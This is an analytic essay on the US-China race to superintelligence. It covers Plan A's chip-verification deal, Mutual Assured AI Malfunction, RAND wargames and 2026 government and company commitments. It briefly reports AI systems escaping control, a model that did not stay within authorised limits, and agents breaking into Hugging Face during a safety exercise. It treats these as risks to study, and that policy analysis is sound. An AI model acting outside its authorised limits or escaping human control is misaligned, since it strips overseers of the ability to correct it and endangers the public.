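| D: Race to ASI | Develops artificial superintelligence (ASI) as fast as it can | Does the same | Superintelligence by early 2031, probably beyond human control |

The authors rank all three options below their deal. They think sabotage would cause only a modest delay and would destroy the trust the two countries would need for a later agreement. Plan B is also easy to get wrong, and if it fails, it turns into Plan D with the two sides already attacking each other. They would advise a President facing the choice at the end of Plan B to reject both options and look for something better.

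They prefer Plan C to Plan D, which gives safety work the least time, but still consider Plan C a bad plan. A few months is probably too little time to make superintelligence safe. Even if the safety work succeeded, a small group might control the result, and the risk of a third world war would be too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks that under present racing conditions people are more likely than not to lose control of AI, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for anyone to follow.

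Their ranking is separate from their forecast, which gives Plans B and C a combined probability of 40 per cent and Plan D 30 per cent. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi describes Plan D as the path the world was on before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and is mostly still on.

The case against Plan B seems sound. Israel could bomb reactors because the countries it attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China has them. Chinese laboratories also have their own engineers, and China could attack American data centres in return.

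Plan C works only if the government can make a company stop. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, and that a presidential candidate could easily win votes by promising to take the companies over. Nationalisation would make a pause easier to order, but it would also add to the project's worry about who controls the result.

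Some critics reject the premise, shared by all these plans, that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, finds the project implausible for this reason. If he is right, Plan D is much less dangerous than the authors think, Plan C wastes a few months, and Plan B risks a war for little benefit.

### What a four-month pause costs

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and pauses for four months to work on safety. The table measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. The last column again assumes that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months. At the start, the leader's systems can handle tasks 4.8 times as long as the rival's can.

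| What the rival does | Leader's position after the pause | Length of task, leader compared with rival |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its normal pace | 5 months ahead | 2.4 times |
| Doubles its pace | 1 month ahead | 1.2 times |
| Steals the model on the last day | Level | Equal |
| Steals it on the first day, but develops it at half pace for lack of chips | 2 months behind | 0.7 times |
| Steals it on the first day and develops it at normal pace | 4 months behind | 0.5 times |

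If the rival keeps its pace, the four-month pause shortens the leader's nine-month lead to five months. If the rival steals the leader's technology on the first day and keeps advancing, the leader finishes the pause four months behind, a loss of 13 months. The leader could end the pause as soon as it discovered the theft, but it might not discover it. Fuchs confessed more than four years after giving the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. A government unaware of a similar theft could finish its pause believing it was still five months ahead.

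Aschenbrenner therefore has good reason to emphasize security so heavily, since a country can't rely on its lead to give it time for safety work if a spy can copy the model. The example also suggests doing the safety work early, when a rival would gain less from stealing the model. In 2026, estimates of the American lead ran from three to eight months, so a four-month pause would have used up between half the lead and all of it.

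### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the race and argues that they are reasons not to race. It infers three dangers from two premises.

1. *Superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage.* It must therefore be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, and it must arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress.

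2. *Governments put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would do.* A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

3. *A race could therefore start a war.* If both premises hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited attack on data centres, by hacking or with conventional missiles, to be less dangerous than waiting.

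4. *Losing control would be more likely and more harmful.* A system that can overpower every army is the worst kind to lose control of, and sudden progress leaves the least time to learn how to control it.

5. *Victory could end democracy in the winning country.* The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

They also consider ways the United States might avoid a war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its power stations, data centres and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety. Better security would stop China from keeping up by stealing American work, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

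The first premise is the most doubtful, for the reasons Fearon gives about nuclear forces. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument only slightly, because they only borrow the premise from people who want to race. If it is false, the main military reason for racing disappears too. But their argument would then do little to persuade someone who wants a lead for economic reasons, and they acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

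It is less certain that fear would lead to war. A government that sees a mortal threat may still not attack, because the threat is uncertain and an attack could bring immediate nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union knew about the American bomb project years before Hiroshima, and it responded by spying and building its own bomb. The precedent is imperfect, since the two countries were allies until 1945 and the early bomb was not decisive, but it suggests that a rival will prefer theft to attack while theft works. Aschenbrenner calls for much better security, which his plan requires, but by preventing theft it could make an attack more likely.

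The danger of losing control follows more directly. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that sudden progress makes it more likely. That is hard to dispute for anyone who expects a century of military progress in a decade.

The domestic danger of a decisive lead depends on how many people its holder needs in order to use it. From 1947 a civilian commission held the American atomic bombs while the Air Force had the aircraft, so neither could use the bombs alone. A government could try to divide control of an AI system in a similar way, but a system that can act without crews or factories would remove much of the protection that came from needing many people's cooperation.

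### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

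Restraint looks easy with these numbers. If the rival holds back with probability q and racing alone is worth w, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth wq + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better if q is greater than 1/(11 − w).

| Value of racing alone (w) | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back (q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | Racing is always at least as good |

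With their value of 2, a government should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race. A government that thinks winning alone would be almost as good as mutual restraint needs much more confidence that the rival will hold back, and one that thinks winning alone would be better than mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about w, the value of winning alone. He fears a close race as much as they do, but thinks a comfortable American victory would be good.

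In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build one. It would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful while companies are building the most advanced systems for ordinary customers.

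In the 2025 collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who studied attacks on nuclear facilities with Fuhrmann, argues that a faster arrival of AGI could be more stable. One reason to think so is that a quick transition would shorten the period in which a rival could see defeat coming and still prevent it. American talk of preventive war lasted from 1946 to 1954, and a transition of a few months would leave less time for such ideas to win support. But a government that expected a quick transition might attack earlier and on weaker evidence, because waiting for better evidence could leave it too late to act. A faster transition also wouldn't reduce the danger of losing control of AI, so it could make war less likely and still leave everyone worse off.

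### Stopping after one side has won

One critic of AI 2040 answers Branwen's question by proposing that the winner stop. The critic expects some country or coalition to gain unchallenged military supremacy eventually, by agreement or by war, because hostile powers seem unlikely to go on improving their AI forever without one getting far enough ahead to disarm the others. The winner would then have no rival to race against, so the critic thinks it should keep its AI at roughly the level of very able humans and put off anything much smarter for a long time, perhaps a century.

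The reasoning is that keeping the peace is a fairly narrow task. AI systems would watch for secret weapons programmes and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Designing ever smarter successors, each of which has to remain trustworthy, is much harder. People might therefore have good reason to trust a system with the first task but not the second.

The winner would have to disarm every other nuclear power. The critic hopes that most would agree in exchange for a guarantee of their sovereignty and a larger share of future wealth, and suggests that tiny drones might disable the weapons of those that refused. Fearon's objection that a disarming attack has to succeed against every weapon also applies to using drones this way. Such an attack is also the kind of drastic act that Branwen doubts any government would choose.

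Other participants in the discussion raised several objections:

- **Supremacy may never come.** Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that the world would probably face a great war, a collapse of population or a single government by the end of the century. The critic replied that Russell had not expected military technology to slow down, whereas AI will speed it up. The objector thought agreements such as the limit on missile defences had also kept the peace.

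- **A pause now would be simpler and safer.** The critic agreed, and offered the later pause as a fallback in case governments refuse an earlier one.

- **Waiting longer may not help.** A defender of Plan A argued that five years of study could show whether human-level systems were trustworthy, while the problems of controlling something far smarter might not yield to a longer pause. The critic answered that five or ten years is only about two election cycles, too short for the public to understand and accept such a change.

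- **The winner might never restart.** Rulers who enjoyed their supremacy could keep the pause to protect it. The critic would set dates in advance, with the next advance in AI after 100 years and the first ship to another star after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population voted against it.

The last objection is the most serious because nobody would be strong enough to make the winner keep to its dates. The opposite failure is just as easy to imagine, since the people who had just won with AI would be rich, popular and used to building more of it.

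## Proposals to bargain over an AI lead or to insure against one

Under Plan A, the deal that the AI Futures Project prefers to racing or sabotage, the United States would bargain with China while still ahead. The two governments would jointly control AI chips and decide how capable AI may become. Other proposals would forbid superintelligence until it is safe, threaten sabotage to deter attempts to monopolise it, or prepare a country to survive a rival's lead.

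### How Plan A would work

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, gives two reasons to expect China to agree to it. China's leaders would share American fears about losing control of AI, and a country that is losing the race would gain from an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The deal has four parts.

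1. *Joint control of new chips.* Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. The two governments would order them to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check.

2. *A count of existing chips.* Most are in data centres so large that they are hard to hide. Officials would trace the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent.

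3. *Audited data centres.* All these chips would go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts its initial cost at under $10 billion.

4. *A shared ceiling on capability.* Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems for safety research before going on to superintelligence.

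Both countries would open their data centres together, which would ease the sequencing problem of 1946.

### The chips that nobody finds

The proposal treats the missing 1.5 per cent of chips as a time limit. A government that hid that many chips and built the most dangerous AI it could would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, by the proposal's calculation, so the two countries should finish their safety work before then. The count excludes phones and home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one leading model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, too many for any government to use in secret.

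The estimate of 98.5 per cent is plausible but leaves limited room for error. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be about three million. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors would find some of these and others would wear out, but smugglers would also have had three more years to bring in chips.

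Astral Codex Ten also makes the much stronger claim that American auditors would see at least 98.5 per cent of China's own chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the deal. China would have only about 8 per cent of the world total at that point, so at the top of the range it would be hiding the equivalent of more than a sixth of its share.

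A hidden stock of chips would matter less as the legal stock grew. If legal computing power increased a hundredfold by 2033 and the hidden chips stayed the same, their share would fall from 1.5 per cent to 0.015 per cent. Under the proposal, AI would therefore improve mainly through more chips, while governments held back new software methods, because a secret project could copy the methods but not the chips.

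### What happens if the deal collapses

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that these extra chips would make a breakdown much more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also use every software method the deal had banned, since companies would have had to publish them.

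In the comments on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader objects that some research takes a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. This changes the figures a lot, because if a tenth of the original year were such work, the explosion would still take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. Even 37 days would give other governments very little time to notice and respond.

Plan A tries to prevent this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other regularly sent an encrypted message. Both would keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the new data centres, and the two would return to roughly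 the old balance.

Forethought doubts that this would work, for three reasons. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the cheating government could have copied its improved AI elsewhere. That government might also send troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Finally, the other government might decide not to act. If the United States cheated, China would be reluctant to destroy American data centres because it would expect to lose its own, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

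Better equipment might solve the first two problems, but not the third. Forethought suggests that AI systems could order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

It also warns that China would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres. In the scenario, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. Destroying the new data centres would restore the ten-to-one ratio of American to Chinese computing power, but China would keep what it had learned from published American research.

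Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that this version could be easier to enforce, but a reply in its comments points out that software leaks to secret projects. The reply is fair, and it makes the choice depend on how well inspectors can count chips. If they can find nearly all of them, a secret project is a smaller danger than a sudden collapse, and Forethought's version looks better.

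### How the two governments would settle disputes

The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, to which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied, argues that Plan A contains only half a deal because it describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power but gives no procedure for deciding what AI companies may do. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the US President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout until Xi gives in.

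The reviewer argues that agreements exist largely to replace this kind of bargaining, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without an agreement. A government might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, could decide that it would suffer less than the United States if both lost their computing power.

Kokotajlo answers that his team debated how much structure to include and that he would welcome a better design. He says openness plus the threat of destruction would still improve on the present. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the deal to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials on both sides were in constant contact. The comparison reasonably shows how two rivals can manage daily business, but those governments were fighting a common enemy, and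 their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it.

Other countries would also have to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Canada and Mongolia would bargain for their own interests. One critic quoted by thezvi cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is an easy target. Thezvi replies that this would be manageable if the economics worked.

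### Whether China would agree and comply

China might not think it needs a deal. The reviewer notes that China, though behind in AI, leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other industries. Even if the American lead would prove decisive, Chinese leaders might not believe it. Kokotajlo concedes that this would significantly weaken the case that China would agree. He adds that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China catches up, the United States should become keener to make one.

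His answer explains why one side would always be interested in a deal, but both sides have to be. The leader is most useful as a partner when it has the most to give up, which is also when it is most tempted to continue alone.

China might also sign the treaty and then cheat. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that each government could always gain power by building AI slightly more capable than the treaty allowed. Greater fear of AI would lead governments to agree on a lower ceiling, but they would still want to exceed it. Another participant replied that governments sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. Plan A does not depend on that, because it assumes cheating and tries to limit what cheating could achieve. The ceiling is harder to police than the chips, however. A third participant imagined American regulators,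 already busy with dozens of other complaints, trying to determine whether an Indian company had found a forbidden method. By the time they had an answer, everyone else would have copied the method. This participant doubted that such rules could slow software progress by more than half.

The team behind Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

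### A treaty against superintelligence

Another group of researchers has published the full text of a draft agreement that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. It would start with the United States and China, limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Verification would resemble Plan A's, with officials finding existing chips and monitoring their use. But Plan A has a rising ceiling and a target date, while the draft agreement would keep its limits for as long as the danger lasted.

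The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. They consider this a small loss because they doubt that the leader could control superintelligence any better than its rivals could, in which case the lead would only make the United States the first to risk an accident. An American government that expected to control superintelligence would be giving up a great deal.

Plan A expresses sympathy for a complete halt but argues that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, which is some evidence for this view. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that opposes building superintelligence, argues the opposite in a comment that thezvi reprints. He expects people who use AI to solve the safety problem to arrive at wrong answers and go ahead anyway.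 He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because its failures might persuade leaders to stop.

Some readers of Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip industry, including the machines that make chipmaking equipment. One of them estimated that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of a treaty would not immediately restart a race. Kokotajlo's team replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth far more in a world with few other chips.

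### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage and propose using the threat of it as a deterrent, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the methods they have in mind, including hacking, insiders who tamper with a model, and physical attacks on data centres and their supporting infrastructure.

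MAIM does not need a treaty or a shared ceiling. *5 Plan A scenarios* presents it as a simpler alternative to Plan A, in which each side accepts that the other may act forcefully if it sees steps towards superintelligence. Supporters hope that AI would then develop more slowly, on terms that the main powers at least tacitly accept. Under MAIM, the country that is behind can use sabotage to stop the leader, whereas in Plan B the leader uses it to stay ahead.

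Deterrence of this kind has three requirements, and critics have raised doubts about all of them. The first is that a state has to know a rival is close to a monopoly before the state can act. Plan A's reviewer points out that radar stations that can detect a launch help nuclear deterrence work, and that each side knows the other has them. A government trying to detect an intelligence explosion might have only a panel of experts who disagree. The reviewer was criticizing Plan A, but the point applies more strongly to MAIM, which would have to rely on spies, whereas Plan A has inspectors.

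The targets also have to be within reach, as they are at present because leading models need enormous data centres. A state could spread the work over many small sites, but the largest such attempt has so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten. A harder problem is that an attack may come too late. Forethought's worry about Plan A, that a cheating government could copy its AI elsewhere before losing its data centres, applies equally here.

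Finally, the victim has to respond with restraint. Placing data centres far from cities could reduce deaths, and hacking is less provocative than a missile. But the victim may have nuclear weapons, and its economy may depend on the data centres its rival has just destroyed. Friedman argues that vulnerable infrastructure does not necessarily make a relationship stable. If both countries' data centres are easy to destroy, each may worry that the other will attack first.

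MAIM may therefore deter a slow and visible bid for superintelligence much better than a fast or secret one. That would still be useful, because a government that had to hide its project or move it underground would probably lose time.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy and a proposal by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, aim to let a country survive another state's lead in AI. If they succeeded, governments would have less reason to race or to attack.

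Mazarr's proposal combines restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint means that the leader does not seek enough superiority to put its rivals at its mercy, and assurance means persuading them that it is not seeking it. Resilience is the ability to absorb whatever a more advanced state might do. It could include Fearon's measures for protecting nuclear forces, such as disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and repairing weaknesses in power grids and hospitals before a rival's AI can exploit them.

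Resilience is the most dependable of the three because it does not require trust. Assurance depends on trust, as does Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but backup systems and well-hidden missiles work whatever the leading state intends. They also take years to build, so a country has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

A leader has reason to pay for such insurance too, since its lead may not last. If a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and that preparation would halve the damage, it should be willing to spend up to 5 per cent of what it stands to lose. That is a very large sum if the loss is national independence.

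Resilience can conflict with the other proposals. Plan A and MAIM both require data centres that a rival can destroy, so a country that protected its data centres would weaken the threat that both proposals depend on. Rivals might also see strong defences as preparation for an attack, particularly if they could stop missiles. Protection against a foreign government may be of little use against an AI system that has escaped everyone's control.

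### What the leader gives up, and when

| Proposal | What the leader gives up | When | Why it might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Its lead in software and most of its advantage in new chips | At the start, preferably at least a year before AI can automate programming | It can see what its rival is doing and has about ten years for safety work |
| Draft agreement | Its lead, and superintelligence itself for as long as the danger lasts | In stages, beginning as soon as possible | It doubts that anyone could control superintelligence |
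| MAIM | The chance of sole control, and the safety of its data centres | As soon as rivals can make a believable threat, whether it agrees or not | Backing down costs less than a war |
| AGI Rideout | Money and effort, but not the lead | Years before a rival might pull ahead | It may not stay in front |
| Mazarr's proposal | The pursuit of overwhelming superiority | Before rivals feel threatened enough to attack | Rivals have less reason to strike first |

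Of these proposals, the two agreements would require the largest concessions, and require them early. As with the choice over MIRVs, waiting makes the bargain harder to enforce. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The leader would therefore have to make its largest concession while the danger was still in dispute.

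Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about who should move first, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. He believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. If he is right, the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead, and would still have something to offer when negotiations began. If Chinese laboratories can advance on their own, an eight-month lead would disappear after eight months of an American halt, or after 16 months at half speed.

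## What governments and AI companies had prepared by late 2026

By November 2026 the United States was restricting China's access to AI chips and had set up a new task force to maintain the US lead in AI. The White House had not publicly explained what it would do if that lead became decisive or ended. Most of the promises that companies and the US and Chinese governments made that autumn were voluntary, and the most striking one was not in writing.

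### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

The closest thing to a rehearsal comes from outside government, in RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Participants play the President's senior national security advisers and have two hours to recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI. RAND researcher Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at about 13 people per session.

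Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six sessions of one scenario. It has two turns.

1. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months.

2. A leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

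In both turns, the players first had to decide whether to believe a technical claim. They wanted the government to have experts who could check such claims and an agreed way of working with the companies. Many recommended investing public money and relaxing energy rules. Some options would have given AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players' advice then depended heavily on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those who worried most about safety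 were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

This is useful evidence of how such arguments go, but it is weak evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage caused the players' advice. Players who already favoured confronting China may have found that advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test whether the belief affects the advice by giving some groups an intelligence briefing that AGI confers a lasting lead and others one that it doesn't.

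If beliefs about the advantage AI would bring do shape the advice people give, a mistaken estimate could itself be dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would put American security at serious risk.

In the second turn of the scenario, the United States has the lead, if the company is right. Even then, the company asks for government support, and the players spent much of their time on how to help American laboratories. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the advantage would last and what AGI would be good for, but that leaves officials to answer the most important question during the crisis.

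*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in the RAND series, recommends playbooks for the government and better monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads. The government would still have to adopt these recommendations.

### The stated purpose of a lead

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race but names no finish line equivalent to the Moon landing, the goal President Kennedy chose.

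Later statements are no more specific about how the race would end. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a clearer purpose the same day. He said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This purpose can justify a lead of any length, since there will always be another attack to defend against. His claim about Chinese models is also wrong as stated. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models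 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A longer American lead would help defenders, but the leading models can also be stolen, misused or poorly supervised.

The 2026 National Defense Strategy comes closest to describing an end point. It says "a decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans and that China could also accept. This claim is about the rivalry as a whole, and the strategy gives AI no particular role in reaching that peace. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call the claim unsupported because China's leaders will decide for themselves whether to accept such a peace.

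China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, within days of the American plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed international cooperation, shared technology and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Because the plan concerns rules for all countries, it does not cover what China would do with a lead of its own. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants rules because it is behind, would ignore them at home and would benefit if they slowed the United States. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb when it proposed banning the weapon in 1946, so that proposal served its interests in much the same way. But rules that help the country that is behind can still be worth having, and China's motives are not enough to decide whether its proposed rules are.

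Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and propose no policy for the time after that. According to the article's closing note, an AI model largely wrote the part containing these estimates, so they need independent support. Dodge and Hochberg also maintain that computing power cannot be inspected well enough for a treaty, yet their alternative requires officials to track chips well enough to keep them away from China. They could answer that export controls still do some good when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one side evades may leave the other worse off.

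### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers). According to Dodge and Hochberg, the flaws affected every major operating system and browser, and the oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That month Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated network attack set by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too by May, so Anthropic's lead on that test lasted less than two months.

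Anthropic had a plan for those weeks. It kept the model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports, and gave selected defenders access to find and repair flaws first. The British institute also had access for testing. This is a rare case of a company preparing to use a lead for a limited purpose and a limited time.

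Dodge and Hochberg rightly object that Anthropic only delayed the danger, but Anthropic could not have done more by itself. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws the defenders repaired. Once a flaw is found, the maker has to write a fix and users have to install it. A few weeks would have been enough for some widely used programs but far too little for old equipment that nobody updates.

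Governments moved more slowly. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". In May Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from "non-state actors". Mythos Preview had made that risk much easier to take seriously. But the two governments had only agreed to talk when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the British test.

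Trump signed the main American response, NSPM-11, on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. More broadly, Trump uses the memorandum to criticise the armed forces and intelligence agencies for adopting AI too slowly. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, officials must also work with "willing" companies to protect the companies' best models from theft. This is sensible preparation for a lead, since theft could end it overnight, but companies can decline to take part.

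The episode shows that in April 2026 a private company decided who could use its model and for what, whereas a government commission had held the atomic bombs of the late 1940s. It doesn't show how far ahead of China the United States was, because both companies in the contest were American.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

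The first step is the easiest to take alone, because working with outside evaluators need not take a company much time. Coordinating the pace is much harder, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. David Sacks, who stepped down as Trump's AI czar earlier in the year but still advises him on AI, was unsympathetic to this difficulty. He supported a slowdown, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports.

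Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave up a new product while its competitors were releasing theirs, which is more convincing evidence of restraint than a statement of principle. However, OpenAI still has the model and could reverse the decision.

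On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could catch a company that runs its systems carelessly. The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and it has no legal force.

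### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his announcement. The force has four leaders, who report to the President and his chief of staff. The best known is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer. The force's first task is to keep America the world leader in AI, and it must also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

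Clayton's views fit the first task better. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and he has rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. He may be right about other countries, but his force needs to examine more than the risk of not being first. Aschenbrenner, who strongly favours an American victory, also considered how much of the lead to use for safety work and what to offer China afterwards.

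### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI by 21 September, alongside trade negotiations. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls the AI Dialogue. Their descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. Both governments planned another exchange by the end of November.

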